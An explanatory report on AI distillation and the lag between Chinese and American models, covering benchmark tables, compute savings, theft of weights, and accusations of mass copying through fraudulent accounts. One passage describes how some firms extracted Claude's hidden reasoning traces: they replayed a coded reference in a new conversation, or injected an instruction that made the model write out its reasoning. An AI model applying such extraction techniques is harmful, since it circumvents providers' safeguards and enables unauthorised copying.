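DeepSeek released R1, its first major reasoning model, in January 2025. It used R1 to write and select about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. Epoch AI estimates that these examples came to around 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times the size of the largest set in the 2023 study.

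*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own paper, describes training these students on R1's outputs, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, also describes ordinary fine-tuning on examples. The scores therefore show what a student can learn from text alone. Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the students as trained on R1's full probabilities. All the students in this table are Qwen models, and DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on any of the distilled ones.

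| Model | Parameters | AIME (hard school mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (advanced science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion, 37 billion active per token | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
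| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

How much of the original model's ability a distilled model keeps depends heavily on the test. The smallest model distilled from R1 kept 86 percent of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but only about a quarter of its programming score. A follower that publishes only its best benchmark result can therefore look much closer to the leader than it is. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse on others. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often struggle with tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

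The last row is the most useful comparison because DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size as the distilled one for more than 10,000 steps without a teacher. This model scored well below the distilled one on every test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective for smaller models, but that progress beyond the current limits may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

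### Why the strongest model can be a poor teacher

Controlled experiments often find that the best model available is not the best one to learn from. Guha and colleagues found that models trained on examples from QwQ-32B, a smaller Chinese model, did better than those trained on examples from R1, even though R1 itself beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on a science test and 23 on a set of engineering entrance exam questions. The models trained on QwQ-32B's examples scored about 2 points higher on average when the examples were in programming, and nearly 3 points higher when they were in mathematics.

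Raoof and colleagues compared five AI models by using their outputs to train computer-using agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on the tests, but agents trained on its outputs scored lowest, averaging 11.9 percent. Agents trained on the outputs of GLM 4.7, an older open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, averaged 18.2 percent.

One reason is that a student model can fail to learn from a long or unfamiliar chain of reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. Some solutions were short, and others included long reasoning that reconsidered and checked earlier steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 34.2 percent after training on the short solutions and 27.0 percent after training on the long ones. A 32-billion-parameter student did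 nearly 14 points better with the long ones. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the best mix was one long solution for every four short ones.

The same thing happens when a student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that improving the teacher helped the student at first but made it worse past a certain point. A better teacher was harder for the student to match. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma in collecting reasoning traces. A brief trace may leave out the reasoning that supports the answer, while a detailed one may include it in a form that the student struggles to learn. As a remedy, the paper proposes repairing the student's own attempts.

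Closed models may also work badly as teachers because their owners hide the full reasoning traces, which are visible in open-weight models. This could explain part of GPT-5.3-Codex's poor result, but Raoof and colleagues did not test it separately.

If weaker teachers often work as well as stronger ones, a follower loses less when an American developer cuts off its access, because it can use an open-weight model instead, though that model may also have learned from American ones. But Guha, Raoof and their colleagues compared teachers using students of only 7 or 8 billion parameters, whereas the leading Chinese models have hundreds of billions. In Li and colleagues' study, larger students generally did better with larger teachers, so the strongest American models may be more useful to a large developer than the experiments with small students suggest.

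### Can a student pass its teacher?

A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true. He cited the cybersecurity skill of GLM 5.1, a later Zhipu AI model.

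American developers have seen student models outperform teacher models built by the same company. Anthropic sells a large model, Opus, and a medium-sized one, Sonnet. According to Interconnects, Sonnet was for a time the better of the two, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. Some of the student models in Apple's experiments also predicted text better than their teachers did.

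A student model can surpass its teacher because the teacher is not its only source of ability. It may start from a better base model, learn programming from one teacher and mathematics from another, and then improve on both through reinforcement learning. Copying alone still cannot overtake a leader, because the student pulls ahead through work that its developer adds.

Leading developers also use a form of distillation that doesn't need a stronger model. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly this way. When the model made a common mistake, a judge inserted a hint into its work. The model then learned to match its hinted output without the hint.

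### How much compute does distillation save?

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay suggests that distillation might let a follower reach broad, near-frontier abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It first considers DeepSeek's distilled student models, whose results imply that distillation needs several times less compute on the science test and more than a hundred times less on the easier mathematics test. The gap between these estimates suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability.

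Epoch AI therefore looks for cases where a model kept a wide range of skills. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so it cut the training data needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the full model only about 56 percent of the time. Neither the reduction in data nor the reduction in size converts neatly into a reduction in compute.

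Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the student's training budget is limited and the teacher either already exists or will have other uses. A company that has to build a teacher just to train one student would do better to train the student directly. A copier that distils a rival's model avoids the cost of building a teacher because the rival has already paid for it, which helps explain why copying saves so much. The experiments measured how well models predict ordinary English text, so they are weak evidence about reasoning.

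Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, both think people exaggerate the effect. Zyphra trains on other models' outputs and Lambert works on open models, so both have some interest in the practice staying acceptable, but they also know from experience how hard it is to do.

In February 2026, Lambert accepted that distillation could bring large gains in an area where a developer had done no training of its own. But he doubted that it was crucial to the abilities of Chinese models, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a change in the lag. Adding a teacher model's answers to an existing training programme can unexpectedly make a model worse, and finding out why takes research.

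Lambert went further in August in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, writing that copied examples mainly give a model a start in a new field, such as advanced physics, and that an enormous amount of work follows. He thinks the effect is shrinking because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. Producing these attempts uses most of the compute. Another model could still grade them, but Lambert considers the strongest models too expensive for this and doubts that it would help much.

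Copying would save less if the copied stage made up a smaller share of the total training cost. Suppose copying cuts the cost of one stage by 90 percent. If that stage makes up half the total, the follower pays 55 percent of the full cost. If spending on reinforcement learning grows until the copied stage is a fifth of the total, the follower pays 82 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since developers do not publish breakdowns of their training costs.

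Millidge argued in June 2026 that losing access to American models would not seriously slow Chinese labs. He says Western companies pay human experts to write examples for their models to learn from. Chinese labs could hire Chinese experts to do the same, he thinks, and copy from models only because it is cheaper and easier. In his view, the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied tasks and reliable ways to score them, which each developer has to do for itself.

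His best evidence is R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without any example traces. Its score on the AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, almost matching the finished R1. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English.

R1-Zero may not have been free of copying. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include them deliberately. To check whether the method worked without such data, DeepSeek repeated it on a Qwen model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1. The Qwen model scored 22.3 percent on the same test, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary version. So reinforcement learning can teach reasoning without a reasoning model to copy, but the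 gain was much smaller in this weaker model than in R1-Zero.

Some evidence points the other way. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already has, whereas training on a teacher model's reasoning traces can add new patterns of reasoning. The agents in Raoof and colleagues' experiment also needed examples from a teacher model before reinforcement learning worked at all, but that teacher was a Chinese open-weight model rather than an American one.

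Epoch AI and its critics both say that followers still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. A several-fold saving from distillation is plausible for a developer that has fallen behind in a particular skill, but much less likely for one that has already built its own training programme. Nobody outside the companies has measured the saving for a frontier model. Distillation may be worth most to a follower that has money but few chips, because it can pay to use a rival's model and so, in effect, rent the compute that export controls stop it from buying.

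### What stolen weights would give

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have a working model almost at once. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's R1, and DeepSeek's instructions for running the model require only a few commands and 16 of Nvidia's H800 chips. A large training run may use tens of thousands of chips. Serving millions of customers would also take far more than 16.

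Whoever holds the weights can also improve the model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A thief could do the same with a stolen model, and could also see the full reasoning traces and the probabilities that the owner hides from customers. The weights would therefore be much more useful than a chatbot account for training another model, and would allow distillation in the original sense.

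A model's weights do not reveal the data or the experiments behind them. DeepSeek released its V4 model with open weights and more than 50 pages on its design and training, but only two paragraphs dealt with the training data, according to Raoof and colleagues. Their team ran more than 100 experiments to work out a good recipe for training agents, even though they could download some of the best open models. Someone with stolen weights would have the same problem building a successor.

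The advantage would also fade. Suppose a theft brought a follower level with the leader in the simple model of copying and research described earlier. If the follower did no research of its own, it would lose half of its gain in under three months with fast copying and in about seven months with slow copying. If it copied slowly but did research at nine-tenths of the leader's rate, it would take more than two years to lose half. This calculation favors the follower because it assumes that a follower can build on a stolen model as easily as on its own.

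### What stolen methods would give

Internal documents stay useful longer than weights because a good method can go into several generations of models. They can also record what failed, which developers rarely publish. DeepSeek's paper on R1 is an exception. Its engineers tried scoring each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, and they tried the kind of search that DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play the board game Go. Neither was worth the resources it took. Reinforcement learning also did not meaningfully improve their early models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, so they moved to larger ones. A rival that knew this could have skipped those experiments, but it could not have learned this from a copy of R1's weights.

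Linwei Ding's files on Google's chips and supercomputer software would instead help a company get more out of its compute. The company would still need thousands of chips. If it used chips other than Google's, it would have to adapt Google's designs, much as Soviet engineers had to adapt IBM's. To make Google's chips itself, it would also need a factory capable of producing them.

Ding himself might have been as valuable as the files. The British laser builders found that documents leave out tacit knowledge, and an engineer who takes documents to a new company can also explain them. But Ding would have understood only part of a system that many people built. The trial established what he took, but not how many months or dollars it would have saved a Chinese developer.

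A company that knows its rivals' methods still needs to do research. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models, even though they can learn from others. A method that works on one company's data and chips may need changes before it works elsewhere. American companies can also use the methods that Chinese companies publish, including DeepSeek's.

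### Rebuilding a breakthrough from hints

Sometimes outsiders can reproduce an advance after learning little more than that it is possible. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a large advance in predicting the shapes of proteins. Outsiders at first knew only the outline of how it worked, but a small academic team used that outline to build its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team published its work on the same day in July 2021 that DeepMind released the details of AlphaFold 2.

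RoseTTAFold, the academics' copy of AlphaFold 2, was good but did not match the original. In a standard competition, its predictions scored 80.3 percent on average, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2's. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the academics used about half as much compute as DeepMind, so DeepMind's lead may have come partly from greater resources and partly from details that the outline left out.

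Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, but calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and knew how to run reinforcement learning on a large scale. A lab without these would have needed much longer. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces from its models, so R1 may not have been developed entirely independently.

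Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had a reasoning model working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Anthropic had as much talent as any follower and far more compute than most, so two weeks would be close to the fastest that anyone could copy o1. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the time from announcement to copy understates how far behind the followers were.

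## How much does Chinese AI depend on American models?

Since 2023 the best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months. Chinese developers have collected millions of answers from American models. American officials treat this copying as the main reason the lag is so short, while people close to the Chinese developers call it one reason among several. There is much better evidence on how much Chinese firms copied than on how much the copying helped them.

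### How long is the lag?

The range of four to 14 months comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. By that index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months.

The gap has varied widely around the average. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 scored about 145, two points below xAI's Grok 4, one of the best American models of the time. The main Chinese releases of the next five months, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, also scored about 145, while the best American score rose to 154. By December, DeepSeek's newest model only matched American models from the previous spring.

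Any estimate of the lag in months also depends on the method. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American model's score exactly, so an analyst has to count from the American model with the next higher score, count from the one with the next lower score, or fit smooth lines to both countries' scores. The choice made little difference for DeepSeek's December model. The lag is seven and a half months counting from OpenAI's o3 and about eight counting from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

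The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its standards agency. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and then finds the values that best fit the results:

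chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This lets CAISI compare models that were given different tests on one scale. A model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

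Two months later Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the lag had shrunk to about six months.

### Why some trackers show almost no gap

Other trackers give the gap as a percentage of the leader's score, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top Chinese model 2.7 percent behind the top American one, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, using the LiveBench tests, found that the gap shrank from 15 percent early in 2026 to 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic.

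A percentage like this depends heavily on how hard the tests are. On CAISI's school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. When CAISI asked them to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A tracker could therefore show a gap of about 1 percent or nearly half, depending on which of the two tests it used. Neither figure measures how many months GLM-5.2 was behind.

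Rankings have a similar problem. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, then wrote that China had caught up and that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By mid-September, Kimi K3 was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

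Kimi K3 was also weaker at hacking than its overall rank suggested. British and American government testers asked it to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading models did so 20 times on average.

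### Has the lag grown or shrunk?

Chinese models' lag behind American ones has gone up and down since 2023 without a steady trend. A chart CAISI published with its DeepSeek results in May 2026 showed American models pulling away, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant gap. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 then brought China closer over the summer. Britain's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on a set of short hacking tasks, whereas open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months in 2025.

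American firms pulled ahead again in the autumn. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could now be up to nine months behind. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, so not all of the gap is new.

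Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, and since January 2026 the open ones have been four months behind on average. This is a useful check because the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, but it leaves out Chinese models with closed weights. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's data and found a longer lag on hacking alone.

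| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–25 | All Chinese and American models, many kinds of test | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models from any country | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, four subjects | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
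| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Familiar tests and unreleased models

Chinese models do better on tests whose questions are public. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. For example, the web pages a developer trains on may include the test questions.

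DeepSeek V4 shows the same pattern. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, it was about level with American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate that V4 was eight months behind rests partly on tests DeepSeek could not have seen. CAISI is part of a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly.

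American firms tune their models to tests too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the practice as standard in the industry and says many companies buy training data for whichever tests they are behind on. Tuning to tests therefore distorts the measured lag only to the extent that Chinese developers do it more, and Tveit Ihle's results suggest they do.

Unreleased models also make the true lag longer than the published figures. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use, scored 80 percent on CAISI's test of rewriting programs. Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, scored 61, and GLM-5.2 scored 42. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that GLM-5.2 could be considered four to seven months behind, but only if one ignores Mythos and counts from public release dates. Chinese firms may hold back models as well. Measuring the lag by public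 releases still makes sense for customers, who can only choose among models on sale, but it's a poor guide to which country's laboratories know more.

### What the American companies found

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic identified Moonshot partly because technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff.

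OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House committee on China that month. It said DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The workarounds are evidence of intent, but they do not establish how much of the material went into DeepSeek's models.

The numbers were more than ten times larger by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave figures for five firms. Those figures cover very different periods, so the daily averages below, calculated from Anthropic's totals, make a fairer comparison.

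| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Collected reasoning traces to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Did the same with selected customers |
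| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Cleaned up reasoning traces and graded answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations to Claude |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the total. But DeepSeek collected at about half Alibaba's daily rate during the two weeks that Anthropic counted, so the totals may overstate the difference between the two firms. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly running a resale service to collect them. It gave no volumes for either.

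Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning traces from customers, but several of the firms got them anyway. Each answer from Claude comes with a coded reference to the reasoning behind it, which Anthropic's system uses if the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into the full trace. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

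Moonshot and DeepSeek also depended on Claude more directly. Their customers thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek, but some of the answers came from Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude. The practice exposed customers' secrets, including working passwords for a Russian government database, to an American company. Some users who were impressed by a Chinese model may also have been talking to an American one. CAISI avoided this problem in its tests of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running the models on its own servers.

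### Volume is not capability

Nobody can calculate how many months of progress the 151 million exchanges provided. Some never became training examples. Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software and reinforcement learning tasks. That kind of help may matter as much as copied answers, but it is more like a programmer's work than distillation.

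The exchanges that were used as training examples may have helped a lot or very little. DeepSeek greatly improved its small models with 800,000 examples from R1, and Alibaba collected nearly 190 times as many exchanges. However, experiments by Guha and colleagues showed that the choice of questions can matter more than the number of answers, and that the strongest model does not always produce the best training examples. Anthropic says its research found a significant gain from fewer exchanges than these firms collected, but it does not say how large the gain was.

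Anthropic also has a commercial reason to present the problem as serious. It sells the models that its rivals are copying, and it has asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. Its counts may still be accurate, since it has the server records, but outsiders cannot check how it linked each account to a company.

The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency backed the accusation in their 8 September advisory, which called distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy. An American official familiar with July's talks between the two governments told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people who know how the Chinese developers work disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed, but neither side gave a measurement.

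Reuters' own evidence is more independent because it comes from Chinese documents. It reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI models to write and improve training material in languages other than Chinese.

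These researchers did not hide what they did, so the practice must have seemed normal to them. But most of the projects trained small models for particular jobs, and 10,750 examples is a tiny number compared with what Anthropic describes. The documents show that the practice is widespread in China, but they provide little evidence of how much the largest Chinese models depend on it.

Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models also resemble American ones in measurable ways and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence of deliberate copying than it looks, because a model can pick up the same patterns from the many chatbot answers now on the web.

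### China's defence

When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting where a company had stolen intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. On 1 August *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical magazine, published an article that, according to AI Under Heaven, rejected the charge of theft and presented distillation as a legitimate technique that keeps AI open to the whole world, against American "hegemonic behaviour".

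Moonshot had not publicly answered Anthropic's accusation by late July, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026), and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. In private, some developers seem less confident of their position. One person told Reuters that they had asked China's industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

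The official defence is right that distillation is a legitimate training method, and Anthropic itself says so. But Anthropic's complaint is about false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen passwords, and defending the technique does not answer it. Beijing's policy documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they do not tell anyone to distil American models.

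### Would the lag double without distillation?

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that without distillation the gap between Chinese and American models, currently three to six months, could almost double, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper gives no calculation, but it explains why the effect might be large. American firms now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, and a firm with far fewer chips can copy some of the results through distillation without repeating that work.

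In the simple model of copying and research described earlier, the lag of about four and a half months would nearly double, as Khan claims, if copying slowed by about half, however much research the follower does itself. By this rough estimate, distillation would contribute about as much as all the other ways Chinese firms learn from American ones, including published papers and experienced staff. That is possible, and it fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves a follower several times its compute. Lambert, who thinks the benefit is shrinking, would probably consider the estimate too high. If distillation also frees chips for a firm's own experiments, cutting it off would slow the firm's research too, and copying would not need to slow as much for the lag to nearly double.

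Even if Khan is right, China would be roughly six months to a year behind without distillation, compared with seven to eight years for the Soviet bloc's computers.

The lag seems to have grown in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. This doesn't clearly test his estimate, because Washington also tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American firms released much stronger models. Any of these changes could have widened the gap.

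### ByteDance gives up distilling outsiders

ByteDance is the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because it has ordered its staff to do without other companies' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, announced the ban at a meeting of the AI division in July 2026. He doubted that a company could overtake the leader by copying it, but he admitted that giving up distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind. Executives rarely volunteer such admissions, and this one suggests that ByteDance's rivals do benefit from copying.

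ByteDance's models have attracted less attention than its rivals' since then. DeepSeek and Moonshot took the top Chinese places on LiveBench and the Artificial Analysis index, and Tom's Hardware left ByteDance off its November list of China's frontier laboratories. ByteDance is also missing from Anthropic's list of seven offenders, which is consistent with its staff having obeyed the ban.

The case is a poor experiment in other ways. According to AI Under Heaven, ByteDance had distilled OpenAI's products before banning its staff from distilling closed models in 2023. If staff obeyed that ban, the July ban mainly stopped them from learning from other companies' open-weight models, and ByteDance's slower progress may have begun long before July. But staff may have ignored the 2023 ban, in which case they may be ignoring the new one too. A few months is also a short time to judge the effect,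 since a firm that stops copying falls behind gradually.

ByteDance can withstand the ban better than most companies. It has plenty of income from its other businesses, and Mint reports that the company's Doubao chatbot makes money while DeepSeek's and Tencent's are still free. A small company that fell a few months behind might lose its customers before its own research produced results.

### Which firms need American models most?

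Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argues that distillation matters most to independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, because they are short of good training data. A laboratory inside a large company can use data from the company's other products. ByteDance, for example, has an enormous supply of video, and Xiaomi has data from the devices it sells.

American laboratories pay specialist firms, which hire programmers and consultants to write and check training examples. Xu visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026 and found no comparable industry there. One team told him that it had tried Chinese suppliers and given up because the quality was poor. Such a team can use Claude's reasoning traces in place of the examples it cannot buy.

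Anthropic's February report named only independent laboratories. In an argument published about four months later, Xu took the absence of large companies from that list as a sign of who needed distillation. The September report named Alibaba as by far the largest collector, and also named Xiaomi. This weakens Xu's evidence but doesn't refute him, because he had allowed that large companies might distil too.

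The amount each firm collected doesn't show how much the firm depends on it. Alibaba may have collected so much because it depends on Claude, or because a large company can easily afford to run thousands of accounts. A better test would be whose models fall furthest behind now that American firms have made copying harder. Xu expects the independent laboratories to suffer more, but only temporarily, because he thinks China could build a data industry far more easily than advanced chip-making machines.

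## How much original research and talent does China have?

Chinese laboratories invent as well as copy. Developers in the United States, France and Russia have adopted methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot published, and by one count nearly half of the world's leading AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China. But most of the Chinese inventions make an existing kind of model cheaper to train or run, and the ideas behind such models came mainly from Google and OpenAI.

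### Shrinking a model's memory

DeepSeek's best-known invention is multi-head latent attention, which it introduced in 2024. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each new token draw on earlier ones. For every token it processes, the model computes keys, which help determine whether that token is relevant, and values, which carry the token's content. It stores both in a cache to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation the cache can fill a chip's memory.

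DeepSeek's method stores a short summary of the keys and values instead. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the steps, here in simplified form:

c = W₁h

k = W₂c and v = W₃c

Here, h is the model's internal description of a token, and each W is a table of numbers that the model learns in training. The first step compresses h into a short list, c. The second rebuilds the keys, k, and the values, v, from c. The model has to store only c and a small extra key that records the token's position. In DeepSeek-V3, these total 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token.

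Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B needs 328 kilobytes of cache per token and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). For a text of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 would need 9 gigabytes and Llama 66, and each of the Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek used has 80 gigabytes of memory. Llama's cache is larger partly because the model has about twice as many layers. Layer for layer, DeepSeek's cache is about 3.6 times smaller than Llama's. That is still a large saving, because Llama and Qwen already used an older method of shrinking theirs.

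DeepSeek reports that the compression does not noticeably hurt quality, but other developers may struggle to get the benefit. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) calculated a saving of 2.7 to 4.7 times but could not demonstrate it because of trouble implementing the method.

### Reinforcement learning without a second model

DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), simplifies an earlier OpenAI method called PPO. PPO uses a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict how well the main model's answers will score. Training then encourages answers that score higher than predicted.

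Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the second model. Their model answers the same question many times, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a math problem four times and gets it right once, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

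This cuts the number of models in memory from three to two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The two that remain are the model being trained and a fixed copy, which keeps the first from drifting too far from where it started. But the model has to generate more answers, and Shao and colleagues used 64 for each question. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because every answer scores the same.

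Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised DeepSeek's small mathematics model from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on a test of competition problems. This compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't show that GRPO works better than PPO. GRPO's advantage is that it takes less compute than PPO, and DeepSeek later used it at much larger scale to train R1.

### A million tokens in under a gigabyte

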